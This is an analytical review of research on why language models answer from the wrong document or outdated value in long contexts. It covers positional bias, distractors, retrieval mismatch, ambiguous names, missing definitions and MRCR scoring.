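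The bias also varies between the layers of a model. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, slid a ten-word window along various texts, so that each word occupied every position in turn. At each layer, they measured how much each position contributed to predicting the next word. In the early layers, the last two positions had roughly 30 to 40% of the importance, compared with 20% if all ten counted equally. In the final layer, the last word alone had nearly all of it. The first positions had a smaller advantage, mostly in the early layers. Scrambling the words barely changed these patterns, so they come from the model rather than the text.

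Some growth of recency is unavoidable, because the measure is based on the position where information sits at a given layer, and attention has to move that information to the last token before the model can answer. The four models were also fairly old, with at most 8 billion parameters, and results on ten words may not hold for twenty documents.

These explanations can all be partly true. An attention bias could start with the model's design, grow or shrink with training, and take different forms in different layers.

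### How much accuracy does position cost?

Liu and colleagues also tested the models with the right passage alone. This makes it possible to separate the cost of a bad place from the cost of having 19 other passages at all. The averages below are calculated from the five places they tested with 20 passages:

| Model | Right passage alone | Best place | Average of five places | Worst place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
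| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 88.3% | 75.8% | 61.1% | 53.8% |
| LongChat-13B | 83.4% | 68.6% | 57.8% | 52.5% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 81.9% | 56.3% | 53.3% | 51.8% |
| Claude-1.3 | 76.1% | 60.1% | 58.0% | 55.9% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 27.2 points lower on average when the other passages were added. If the right passage had always been in its best position, the model would have recovered 14.7 of those points, just over half. Claude-1.3 lost 18.1 points and would have recovered only 2.1. Even in the experiment that made the effect of position well known, most of the loss in three of the four models came from the presence of the other passages, wherever the right one was.

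Position seems to matter even less with real search results. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches for passages and adds them to the model's input. They first ran a controlled test like Liu's, giving Qwen2.5-7B five passages. Its accuracy ranged from 79.0% to 82.7% depending on where the right passage was.

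They then moved a wrong passage instead of the right one. To find tempting wrong passages, they showed the model each passage that lacked the answer and measured how likely it was to answer anyway instead of saying that the passage had no answer. They called a passage a hard distractor if that probability was above 80%. When they placed a hard distractor among weaker ones, the model was more likely to answer wrongly if the hard distractor was at either end (36 to 44%) than if it was in the middle (28 to 34%). The positions that make the model more likely to use the right passage therefore also make it more likely to use a wrong one.

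Adding one hard distractor to the five passages lowered accuracy by about 6 points, more than moving the right passage ever did. Hard distractors are also common. The better search systems returned at least one in their top ten results for over 60% of questions.

Cuconasu and colleagues arranged the top search results for 1,500 questions in different orders, including one that put the highest-ranked passages in the model's favoured positions. No order did significantly better than shuffling. With Qwen2.5-7B and the best search set-up, accuracy was 71.7% in the favoured-position order and 71.0% in random order. They argue that a search system ranks misleading passages highly for the same reasons it ranks right ones highly, so an order that moves the right passages into favoured positions moves misleading ones there too.

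This holds for averages, but a user asking about one lease cares about one answer. In Han and colleagues' test with two contradictory health pages, reversing the order changed answers in every model. An average can hide such changes, because some may make a right answer wrong while others make a wrong answer right. Cuconasu and colleagues show that reordering isn't a reliable fix, but they don't show that order never changes an answer.

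### Failing to find the evidence and failing to combine it

When a question needs two passages, a model can fail to find both, or it can find both and still answer wrongly. Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026) tried to separate these two kinds of failure in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*. They gave five small open models a list of 18 passages, two of which were needed for the answer, and divided the list into a beginning, a middle and an end of six passages each.

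Accuracy depended mainly on which third the two passages were in. When one was in a good third and the other in a bad one, accuracy fell to about the level of the bad one. Moving the passages closer together or further apart within the same third made little difference, typically about 3 points. This disagrees with earlier work, including *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024), which linked errors to the distance between the facts.

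Zhang, Meng and Collier then added a sentence to the prompt identifying the two passages that contained the answer. On questions based on Wikipedia, this raised accuracy in the last third by 4.8 to 11.5 points. The models could apparently combine the facts once the prompt identified the right passages, so the researchers conclude that position hurts mainly by stopping models from recognising the evidence.

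That conclusion is reasonable, but the added sentence both corrects for position and tells the model to ignore the other 16 passages, which would help a model that had read everything and picked the wrong passage. Finding the evidence was also only part of the difficulty. Llama-3.1-8B gave the expected answer to 40.5% of the Wikipedia questions when it had only the two right passages, and to about 23.3% with all 18, so most of its failures would have happened even without the other passages.

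Qwen3-8B, when allowed to reason before answering, did at least as well with 18 passages as with the two right ones.

### How large is the effect in newer models?

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 20-document test with newer models, using 500 questions per language. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, compared with 22 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo in the original experiment. A gap of 2.1 points is about ten questions out of 500, and some of that will be chance. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, had a gap of 6.8 points. Gaps were sometimes larger in other languages, reaching 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic. These figures are for models answering without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek's models gave more even results when they reasoned first.

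The two experiments aren't quite comparable, because Li and colleagues filled the list with random documents instead of close matches, which makes the right one easier to spot. This difference can't explain the whole improvement, though, since Liu and colleagues had also tried random passages, and the 2023 models still did worse when the right passage was in the middle.

The position of the right passage still makes a substantial difference for some recent models. In *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 extracted stated facts almost perfectly wherever they appeared in the input, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell to nearly 50% on questions that needed an inference from text in the middle.

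The results are less clear for long documents with pictures. *SynthDocBench* (Verma, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 200 artificial reports, averaging 51 pages and 17 charts, shown as page images. It grouped 597 questions about charts by whether the chart was in the first, middle or last third of the charts in its report. The middle third was the hardest for five of the eight models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.8%, 71.7% and 78.4% across the three thirds, a clear U shape. Qwen3.5-VL-122B dropped from 82.0% in the first third to 63.5% in the middle and barely recovered in the last. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got worse towards the end, and InternVL3-78B's scores were almost flat.

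Liu and colleagues moved the same passage from place to place, but Verma and colleagues did not do this with their charts. Each third has its own charts and questions, around 200 of them, so a drop of a few points may be chance, and difficult charts in the middle could lower several models' scores at once. The 18.5-point drop for Qwen3.5-VL-122B is too large to be chance alone, but GPT-5.4's 2.1-point drop in the middle could be.

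Other choices, such as the number of pages per image, mattered far more than position here. Gemini's overall accuracy was 36.9% with one page per image and 79.2% with ten. Verma and colleagues report that the most common error was a plausible value that was not in the right chart, which they attribute to misreading. But the value could still be in one of the other charts. Comparing the wrong values with those charts, as in the lease test, would show how many were wrong-source answers.

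### Which source replaces the right one?

The clearest evidence comes from Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), who varied position and surrounding text separately. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, they took maths problems that models could solve easily and put each one at the end or in the middle of up to 64,000 tokens of other text. That text was ordinary prose, maths problems with worked solutions, or maths problems without solutions.

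Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash got 96% right when the problem it had to solve came at the end of 64,000 tokens of other solved problems, and 8% when it came in the middle. With the same amount of ordinary prose instead, it did slightly better in the middle than at the end. The positions and length were the same in both tests, so the middle position alone can't explain the collapse, which happened only when the surrounding text was also full of rival answers.

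Many of the wrong answers also came from the surrounding problems. Across the five models in the first round, 76% of the errors on middle problems matched the answer to one of these, compared with 22% of the errors on end problems. Zhang, Huang and colleagues attribute the 22% mostly to coincidence, since many of these answers are small whole numbers. Each test used only 50 problems, but the difference is too large to dismiss easily.

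Newer models did better when the target was placed among solved problems. Three of the four in the second round stayed within 4 points of their end-position accuracy at 64,000 tokens. Among unsolved problems, accuracy still dropped for all four, by 16 to 56 points depending on the model and length. Those drops are harder to interpret because when a prompt contains many unanswered questions, the user usually wants the last one answered, so moving the target to the middle may remove the main clue to which question the request is about. Zhang, Huang and colleagues accept that interference from similar questions, rather than the middle position itself, could explain the drops.

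Position can therefore make the right source harder to find, but the rest of the context also affects which source the model uses instead. If a model is asked for the notice period in the fifth of ten leases, the explanations predict different mistakes. If the model favours the ends of its input, the wrong notice period should come mostly from the first or last lease. If it tracks order only approximately, as in the clause experiments, more of the errors should come from the fourth and sixth. If it confuses similar sources, the wrong period should come from the lease with the most similar address, wherever that lease appears.

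Moving only the right lease, as most of these experiments do, can't distinguish between the three. The experimenter also has to keep lease A where it is and move lease B. If the model answers "90 days" only when lease B comes first, lease B's position contributed to the model using the wrong source. If the model gives that answer wherever lease B is, something about lease B itself is leading the model to use it.

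## How often do models answer from the wrong document?

When software chooses which documents a model receives, either the search or the model can cause an answer from the wrong one.

Suppose the search finds the right document for a share r of questions. When the search fails, the model answers from a wrong document with probability w. When it succeeds, the model still uses another document with probability m. The overall share of wrong-document answers is then (1 − r)w + rm. With invented values of r = 0.8, w = 0.5 and m = 0.05, this share is 0.10 + 0.04, or 14%, and most of the errors come from the search. If r rises to 0.98, the share falls to about 6%, and most of the errors come from the model. Studies usually measure only one of these rates, or only the final accuracy.

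### When the search returns the wrong contract

Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, measured errors in the search step alone. They define document-level retrieval mismatch as the share of retrieved passages that don't come from the document containing the answer. For questions about non-disclosure agreements in a pool of 362 documents, the mismatch was over 95%.

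The standard search cuts each contract into passages, here of 500 characters, and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the question the same way and returns the passages whose embeddings are most similar to the question's.

This works badly for a question like "How much notice does the Mill Street lease require?", which specifies both a clause and a lease. The notice clause in every lease matches the first part, and the address that identifies the right lease is probably on page one, in a different passage. Small differences in wording between near-identical clauses can then decide which one the search returns.

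In one example, the question was whether Evelozcity's agreement let the recipient independently develop similar information. The search returned the heading of another company's non-disclosure agreement instead of the relevant clause.

Reuter and colleagues then had a language model summarise each document in about 150 characters, and put the summary in front of each of that document's passages before computing the embeddings. Every passage of the Evelozcity agreement now included the company's name, and the search found the right clause. Across four collections of legal documents, the summaries roughly halved the mismatch, although it stayed especially high for non-disclosure agreements and privacy policies.

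More detailed summaries did not help further. Two legal experts helped design a prompt for summaries of what distinguishes one agreement from another, such as the parties. With these summaries, the search in the Evelozcity example found the right agreement but returned its introductory boilerplate instead of the clause. Reuter and colleagues suggest that a small embedding model may not be able to represent both a dense summary and a passage well in one list of numbers. Adding a keyword search also reduced the mismatch but made the retrieved text less accurate, perhaps because a company's name appears mostly in the opening lines. *StrucChunk* (2026), a later method for legal search, treats finding the right document and finding the right provision within it as separate problems, and uses the document's headings and sections for the second.

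If a search returns ten passages and one is from the right contract, the mismatch is 90%, but the model could still find the answer in that passage. A mismatch of 95% therefore does not mean that 95% of answers would be wrong. Reuter and colleagues did not test any answers, so their results cover r but not w or m.

Some systems avoid the problem by filtering documents before they compare any text. *FinVeriQA* (2026) describes a system for questions about US company filings that searches only the relevant section of one company's latest filing. This keeps out other companies' text as long as the software identifies the company correctly, but a question about an earlier year would need a different filter. The system can also extract the wrong text for a section. Each heading appears in both the table of contents and the body, and the first version returned a 40-character stub for NVIDIA's risk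 factors instead of nearly 115,000 characters.

### More documents at the same length

When the right document is in the context, extra documents could do harm simply by making the input longer. Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) tested this in *More Documents, Same Length* by changing the number of documents while keeping the total length and the position of the relevant information constant, so each document was longer when there were fewer of them. The questions required the model to combine several facts.

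Most models did worse with more documents, losing up to 20%, while a Qwen model gave consistent results. Neither length nor position can explain the loss. Binding may explain it, because each new document adds another subject whose facts the model has to keep separate. That would agree with the clause experiments, in which the number of groups mattered more than the amount of filler.

The 20% is the largest loss in overall performance, not the average. A model would score lower whether it missed one of the facts or took a fact from the wrong document. The result shows that the number of documents matters, but not how many of the extra errors came from using the wrong document.

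### Sentences that almost answer the question

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) examined the wrong answers more directly, in 18 models. Chroma has a commercial interest in the result because it sells retrieval software, which is more useful if models handle long inputs badly, but it published the code needed to repeat the experiments.

The question asked for the best writing advice the speaker had received from a college classmate. The needle gave the answer, which was to write every week. Chroma wrote four distractors that each changed one thing:

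- The advice came from a college professor.
- It was the worst advice from the classmate, not the best.
- The classmate was from high school.
- The speaker used to think it was the best advice, but no longer did.

Each distractor also gave different advice, such as writing every essay in three different styles, so a wrong answer could show which distractor it came from. Chroma placed the needle and the distractors in long collections of essays or research papers, after checking that the collections did not already answer the question.

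Even one distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. The distractors' effects became stronger and more uneven as the input grew. When Chroma put all four among research papers, the "worst advice" and "high school" distractors appeared most often in the wrong answers.

Wording may be part of the reason, but word overlap alone can't explain which distractors mislead models. The question and three of the four distractors use the word "advice", while the needle uses "tip". However, the distractor about advice the speaker no longer believed matches the question most closely, and it was not one of the two that misled models most.

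Models also failed in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 tended to say they could find no answer, while OpenAI's GPT models most often gave a confident wrong answer. Both lower accuracy, but only a wrong answer can come from the wrong document. Two models with the same accuracy could therefore pose quite different risks to someone asking about a lease. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking may no longer hold.

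*Doc-to-LoRA Analysis* (2026) studied a system that compiles a document into the model's weights instead of placing it in the context. On questions that a reference model had answered correctly, 46% of the system's wrong answers matched the right answer to another question about the same passage. The figure was 10% for the base model, which had no access to the document.

The paper does not present 46% as a rate of binding errors corrected for chance, and the confusions are between facts in one passage.

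### Two people with one name

The distractors in *Context Rot* were wrong on a detail, but two documents about different people with the same name can both fit a question completely. *AmbigDocs*, the test that included the two Senator Grundys, covers this case. Lee and colleagues built its 36,098 questions from the Wikipedia pages that list everything a name can refer to, and each question has about three valid answers.

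The percentages below are for models that received no worked examples, calculated from the published results:

| Kind of answer | Llama2-7b | Mistral-7b | Llama2-13b | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete (all answers, each with a full name) | 27% | 33% | 13% | 7% | 39% |
| Some answers, each with a full name | 32% | 42% | 34% | 47% | 25% |
| One answer, no full name | 15% | 4% | 23% | 19% | 12% |
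| Merged | 21% | 19% | 23% | 20% | 21% |
| No answer | 5% | 2% | 8% | 7% | 3% |

About a fifth of each model's answers were merged, even though the share of complete answers varied from 7% to 39%. Two worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-4's complete answers to 59% and lowered its merged answers to 13%, so some of the merging probably happened because the original prompt didn't make clear what kind of answer to give. Mistral-7b's merged answers stayed at 19% with the examples.

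The merged category is also broader than its name suggests. It includes the answer that "Judge Day" was born in Alabama, Rhode Island and Ohio, which is clumsy but might not mean that the model treated several judges as one.

The automatic scoring would count an answer as complete even if the model named both people but swapped their facts. Lee and colleagues read 600 answers and found no such swaps. Matching facts to people was fairly easy in this test, though, because each passage was only about 100 words long and began with its subject's full name.

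The models in *AmbigDocs* are now several generations old. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by adding irrelevant documents and documents with false answers. For example, a question about Michael Jordan's year of birth has two valid answers, 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor, and an altered document gives 1998. The model should give both valid years and reject 1998. With Llama 3.3 70B, the best existing method reached an exact-match score of only 32.60 on 500 questions. That score doesn't distinguish models that answered from a false document from models that left out a valid answer.

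Wang and colleagues also tried giving each document to a separate copy of the model. The copies debated their answers, and another step combined them. On *AmbigDocs*, this improved GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 11.5 points over putting all the documents into one context. The gain could come from less interference between documents or from the debate, and the comparison does not separate the two.

Newer models seem able to tell people apart when the sources give enough information. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) asked five models whether pairs of historical records from the Mongol world were about the same person. Five of the pairs were about different people with identical names. Given only the names, no model got any of these pairs right. When the models also had evidence from the records about dates, relatives and political setting, they got every pair right except in one case, where a model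 declined to decide. Five pairs are too few to give a reliable rate.

### Words that a document defines for itself

A model can receive the right document but not the part that defines a term. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) give the example of a distribution agreement that defines "Trademarks" as only the names listed in an exhibit. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. A model that sees only that clause may conclude that the distributor must report unauthorised use of a similar, unlisted name.

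This can easily happen when software retrieves passages. In Wu and Xiao's contract tests, only 29% to 44% of the retrieved sets of passages included the relevant definition. When the definition is missing, the model uses the word's ordinary meaning, which it learned in training, and its answer still agrees with the clause it cites.

A controlled experiment measured this effect using vocabularies invented for a trading desk and a restaurant group. Without the definitions, GPT-6 Astra got 36.5% of questions wrong when they contained a common word with a new meaning, compared with 12.7% for invented words and 4.2% for words with their usual meaning.

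Most of these errors came from the missing definition. Supplying it raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a smaller model, from 70% to 97%. When DeepSeek wrote its own definition without seeing the source, its accuracy was only 71%, because the definition fixed 86 errors but created 79 new ones. Repeating the question didn't help much either, since DeepSeek repeated 93 of its 229 initial errors in all ten further attempts.

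Errors were harder to fix on questions about real contracts. Without the definition, GPT-5.6 Terra got 320 of 1,500 multiple-choice questions wrong (21.3%). Adding the definition corrected 163 of those answers but made 83 correct answers wrong, leaving 240 errors (16.0%). The 1,500 questions included a larger share of difficult ones than the full collection, for which Wu and Xiao estimate an error rate of 13.2% without a definition.

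The model probably didn't simply ignore the definitions. On a separate set of questions written by people, GPT-5.6 Terra followed a stated new meaning 95.0% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 99.8% of the time. Definitions in contracts often refer to something else, and one of the questions depended on a redacted exhibit.

Some of the remaining errors may come from faults in the test. Language models wrote the answer keys, and when two other models checked 20 of the contract questions, both agreed with the key on only 13. One researcher also reviewed 27 questions from all the collections, mostly ones on which the checking models had disagreed, and judged 14 invalid or insufficiently supported. The figure of about half is therefore a weak estimate of how often GPT-5.6 Terra misuses a definition it has received.

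### Mixing up companies and years

Company filings, like leases, repeat the same headings and similar wording with different values. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, including GPT-5, on 7,500 questions about filings from 43 companies. A third of the questions needed one passage, a third compared companies, and a third followed one company over several years.

Accuracy was 14.35% lower for comparisons between companies and 18.60% lower for questions across years than for the single-passage questions. Jiang and colleagues link these drops to mismatched companies and years, among other errors. They also found that the search often returned passages for the wrong company or year, so both the search and the model's answering seem to contribute.

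The number of passages can't fully explain the drops. Questions across years had a larger drop than comparisons between companies, even though they drew on only 3.0 passages on average and the comparisons drew on 5.6. Two annual reports from the same company are often more alike than reports from two different companies, which would make them easier to confuse. Following a trend may also be harder than comparing two companies. The drops are not rates of confusion, because the three kinds of question differ in difficulty as well as in the number of sources.

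*FINSKILLOPS* (2026) gives an example of a system mixing up years. The question was about a company's position in fiscal year 2025, and the retrieved text included both the filing for that year and later changes to export controls. The system answered using the later events. This was a mistake because the question had specified the year, though it is an understandable one, since newer information is usually better.

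### Mixing up patients

Confusing two patients' records could be more harmful than confusing two leases, but published tests rarely measure it, and many are designed so that it can't happen. *Evaluating Biomedical Reranking for LLM-Based Question Answering over Longitudinal Clinical Notes* (2026) used notes from 200 patients but searched only the right patient's notes for each question. This design makes sense for a hospital that already knows who the patient is, and the paper states that it does not test searches across patients.

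Errors within one patient's record are better documented. *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI* (2026) describes answers that mixed up the dates of visits, confused medications or attributed a family member's condition to the patient. In each case the information was real, but the model attached it to the wrong thing. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), a multiple-choice test on hospital discharge summaries, includes wrong options that confuse events from different admissions. When a model chooses one of these options, readers learn more about its mistake than they would from a single accuracy score.

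The best evidence against frequent mix-ups comes from May, Greß and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Just-in-Time Clinical Oncology Analysis With Large Language Models*. They gave 240 artificial letters, each about a different lung cancer patient, to Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked it to extract 14 facts about every patient. Accuracy was above 98% for most facts. Error rates were higher for complicated facts, such as survival times, but rarely exceeded 5%. Inconsistent date formats were one of the main causes of errors.

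If Gemini had often taken facts from the wrong letter, it could not have scored this well. Some mix-ups would not lower the score, however, such as confusing two living patients when extracting whether each patient is alive. Accuracy was also slightly higher for some facts when the batches of letters were smaller. When May and colleagues asked how many patients met certain conditions, exact counts became less reliable as the number of letters grew, but they were rarely off by more than 1.5% of the letters, or about four patients out of 240.

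Results were much worse in a test with mixed tasks. In *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads* (2026), a single agent handled a batch of clinical tasks that involved finding information, extracting it and calculating doses. Its accuracy fell from 73.1% with 5 tasks to 16.6% with 80. When a separate agent handled each task, accuracy fell from 90.6% to 65.3%.

Confusion between patients or tasks could explain the large gap at 80 tasks, but the single agent could also have skipped tasks or run into output limits. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations. The separate agents also lost about 25 points even though each had only one task, so at least some of the decline probably had another cause.

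### Citing the wrong page

Asking a model to cite its evidence shows more directly which source it used. *CiteVQA* (2026) measures how often models locate the right page when they answer questions about documents. Google's Gemini 3 models found it more than 87% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 found it 69.3% of the time. Qwen3-VL-235B found it 64.4% of the time with one document and 50.5% when the evidence was spread over several.

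These figures show that some frontier models still had difficulty finding the right page in the first half of 2026. They don't measure how often models answer from the wrong document, because the wrong page may belong to the right document, and a model can cite the wrong page for a correct answer.

A benchmark can also mark a citation wrong when the cited page supports the answer. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined 196 questions from an existing test that supplies 15 candidate pieces of evidence for each. For 47 of the questions, a candidate not listed as correct supported the same fact as one that was. Suppose a landlord's covering letter repeats the 30-day notice period in lease A. A model that cites the letter has given the user good evidence, and a model that cites lease B has not, but a benchmark that accepts only the page in lease A would mark both wrong.

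## What happens when a conversation holds several versions of the same thing?

In a long conversation, the competing sources are often versions of the same thing, such as four drafts of a letter or three corrections to a moving date. They share a subject and most of their wording, so a name or an address no longer distinguishes them, and sometimes only their order does.

The best-known test of this is multi-round co-reference resolution, or MRCR. It works like this:

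1. The model receives a long artificial conversation in which a user asks for short pieces of writing, such as a riddle about cars or a formal letter about erasers, and an assistant writes each one.
2. Several of the requests are identical. The user might ask for a riddle about cars eight times and get eight different riddles.
3. At the end, the user asks for one of the riddles by number, with a random string in front of it. In an example from Mai and Attia (2025), in *HELM Long Context*, the model had to return the sixth riddle about cars, starting with "dejbsyVpvK".
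4. A script gives the answer 0 if the random string is missing. Otherwise it compares the answer with the right riddle and gives a score between 0 and 1 for how much of the text matches.

Each of the eight riddles is a needle, so this would be an eight-needle item. In the clause experiments, models often made up for an imprecise sense of order by matching a word from the question. Here, the words "riddle about cars" fit all eight riddles equally well, so matching only narrows the choice to those eight. The model has to track which riddle came sixth or, if it reasons in writing first, find them all and count.

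### From one needle to eight

Mai and Attia trace MRCR to Google's report on Gemini 1.5 and to *Michelangelo*, a 2024 paper by Vodrahalli and colleagues. OpenAI later published a version that anyone can run, and corrected it in December 2025. Its hardest setting uses eight needles.

Developers wanted a harder test because finding a single needle had become easy. In *Sabiá-4 Technical Report*, Laitz, Almeida and colleagues (2026) turned to MRCR because most current models scored above 98% on the single-needle test the team had used before. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash could find a single needle even when the document nearly filled the context.

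Models did much worse when they had to pick out one of several near-identical texts, as MRCR requires. Mai and Attia tested models from 2025 on inputs of up to about 128,000 words. GPT-4.1 scored 97% on multiple-choice questions about novels, 88% on questions about short passages hidden among others, and 21.4% on MRCR. No model scored above 25.6% on MRCR. All three tasks used long inputs, so length alone can't explain the gap. But the answer format may explain part of it, since MRCR requires the model to copy out a whole text, while a multiple-choice question needs only one letter.

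Scores from different versions of the test are hard to compare. Google's published results for Gemini 2.0 came from an internal version that outside researchers could not run. According to R&D World, Google has since switched to a version with eight needles.

### Wrong riddle or bad copy?

The text-overlap score comes from a standard tool in the Python programming language. The tool finds stretches of text that appear in both the answer and the right riddle, in the same order, and calculates

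overlap = 2M / T

M is the number of characters in the matching stretches, and T is the total number of characters in both texts. Two identical texts score 1.

Suppose every riddle has 1,000 characters. A model that picks the right one but stops after 600 characters scores 2 × 600 / 1,600, or 0.75. A model that perfectly copies the wrong riddle still scores above zero, because two riddles about cars share some words and letter sequences. If 200 characters match, it scores 2 × 200 / 2,000, or 0.2. But a model that picks the right riddle and reproduces only a small part of it could also score 0.2, so we can't tell from the score alone whether the model chose the wrong riddle or copied the right one badly.

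An average score is even harder to interpret. A model could average 75% by copying three riddles out of four perfectly and scoring zero on the fourth because it copied the wrong one, or by choosing the right riddle every time but stopping after 600 characters.

If every copy is exact, the average gives an estimate of how often the model chose the right riddle. If p is that share and s is the typical overlap between two different riddles, the average is p + (1 − p)s, so p = (average − s)/(1 − s). If s were 0.2, a value made up for illustration, an average of 73.8% would mean the model chose the right riddle about 67% of the time, and 96.3% would mean about 95%.

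By the same reasoning, a model that copied one of the eight riddles at random, without mistakes, would score 1/8 + 7/8 × 0.2, or 30%. It would score 12.5% even if wrong riddles scored zero. A model that scores below 12.5% must therefore be doing something other than confusing the riddles, such as leaving out the random string or copying badly.

An experimenter can separate the two errors simply by comparing each answer with all eight riddles, as in the lease test. The riddle that the answer most resembles is the one the model chose, and the overlap between them measures how accurately the model copied it. Counting wrong choices by position would also show whether models that miss the sixth riddle tend to return the fifth or seventh, as expected from the clause experiments.

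### How the scores changed in 2026

The table below gives eight-needle scores in per cent for three ranges of input length. The first five rows come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic took the Gemini and GPT-5.2 scores in those rows from outside testers at Context Arena. The remaining rows come from OpenAI's page *GPT-6 Astra* and Meta's page *Muse Spark 1.3*.

| Model | 128K–256K tokens | 256K–512K tokens | 512K–1M tokens |
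|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.8 | – | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.4 | – | 24.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.5 | – | 32.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.9 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9 | – | 78.3 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | – | 66.3 | 55.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 91.5 | 73.8 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | – | 98.5 | 98.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 100.0 | 96.3 |

Meta doesn't say how many needles its test used, but the scores it lists for GPT-5.6 Sol match OpenAI's eight-needle scores. Google's figure for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 was 26.3%, according to R&D World, close to the 24.5% in the table.

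OpenAI's models improved especially fast. In March, GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% on the longest inputs, according to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026). When OpenAI announced Astra in September, Willison wrote in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the company "may have vanquished" one of the continuing problems with long contexts.

The lowest scores were no better than guessing. A model that copied riddles at random would score 12.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 10.8%, so it must also have been making some other kind of mistake. Gemini 3 Pro's 24.5% at the longest lengths is also compatible with random choices, although a mixture of good choices and bad copies could produce the same score.

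A newer model doesn't always do better on MRCR. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.2% on inputs of up to 256,000 tokens, while Opus 4.6 scored 91.9%, according to thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 2*. As the writer understands it, the older model got its score by using a very large reasoning budget, which the newer one doesn't support. If so, MRCR partly measures how much a model can write down before it answers.

Reasoning effort matters for the other high scores too. OpenAI lists the best result across all effort settings, and Meta tested Muse Spark 1.3 at its maximum setting. Anthropic let Opus 4.6 reason for up to 64,000 tokens. A user who chooses a faster setting may get a lower score from the same model.

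### What a near-perfect score means

Astra's scores show that a model can keep eight versions of a text apart across most of a million tokens. Imprecise tracking of order, as seen in small open models, therefore doesn't have to cause wrong answers in the best models of 2026. The scores can't show whether Astra tracks order more precisely than small models do or compensates by counting in its reasoning.

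But MRCR specifies exactly which text the model should return. The request gives the kind of text, the topic and the number, and even says "1 indexed", which means that counting starts at one, not at zero as in many programming languages. Someone working on a letter to a landlord is more likely to ask for "the version before you made it so formal". The model then has to work out which draft the user means. MRCR doesn't test that step, so a model could score 100% and still return the wrong draft.

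The eight riddles are also equally valid, whereas people usually want the latest version of a draft or correction. A model that can find the second of eight riddles may still use an old address after the user has corrected it.

### When old values keep coming back

Suppose a landlord writes that a lease requires 90 days' notice, then changes this to 60, and finally to 30. If the tenant asks how much notice the lease requires now, the right answer is 30 days, but the conversation also contains the two outdated figures.

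Psychologists use the term proactive interference for cases where earlier material makes later material harder to recall, as when someone writes last year's date in January. Retroactive interference is the reverse, as when learning a new phone number makes the old one harder to remember. A model shows proactive interference when it is asked for the current notice period and answers "90 days", the earlier figure.

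Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, measured this by giving models a stream of updates to as many as 46 named categories, which they call keys. For example, the value of "visual art" might change from Braque to Pollock, then to Basquiat, then to seascape. They mixed updates to different keys together. At the end, the model had to give the current value of every key, so the answer for visual art was "seascape".

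Accuracy fell as the number of updates grew from 3 to 400 per key, roughly in a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

accuracy ≈ a − b · log(number of updates)

Accuracy therefore fell by about the same number of percentage points with each doubling. The largest models still did fairly well at 400 updates, but the accuracy of nearly all the medium-sized ones had fallen to zero. When all the updates to one key came in a row, accuracy stayed almost perfect up to a threshold that differed between models, and then collapsed.

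The wrong answers were mostly older values of the right key. When there were few updates, they tended to come from just before the final value, much like the neighbouring-group answers in the clause experiments, and they came from further back as updates increased. At the highest loads, models increasingly gave values that had never appeared, or no value, although many of their other errors came from the first few updates.

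More updates also make the input longer, so Wang and Sun ran a second experiment with the length fixed. Every input contained 46 keys with the same number of updates, but the number of keys the model had to report varied. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from almost 100% when it tracked two keys to below 5% when it tracked all 46, a drop that input length can't explain.

Wang and Sun conclude that the tracked keys compete for a limited capacity to resist interference. The experiment supports a limit of some kind, but it varied how many answers the model had to find and write out, while the number of outdated values in the input stayed the same. For someone who wants one current notice period, the result is fairly reassuring, since the model could ignore well over a hundred old values of each key when it had only two current values to report.

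Longer values were a more serious problem. With 20 updates per key, accuracy dropped below 40% in every model when each value grew from one word to ten, and to almost zero in most models at forty words. Contract clauses are often that long, but the test values were unrelated words joined into strings such as "AppleOrangeBanana", which are much harder to copy than a sentence. So, as with MRCR, some errors may be bad copies of the right value.

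### Telling a model to forget

People often mark a correction by saying something like "Forget the dates I gave you earlier." Wang and Sun inserted a similar instruction late in the stream, telling the model to forget all previous updates to a particular key. With 100 updates per key, this improved accuracy by less than 10 points, and it reduced accuracy for GPT-4.1 mini.

The instruction to forget earlier values did change which values the models returned. Errors clustered around the instruction, and models often gave the value just before it, which they were supposed to forget. An instruction to forget "90 days" leaves that figure in the context and may add another mention of the subject beside it.

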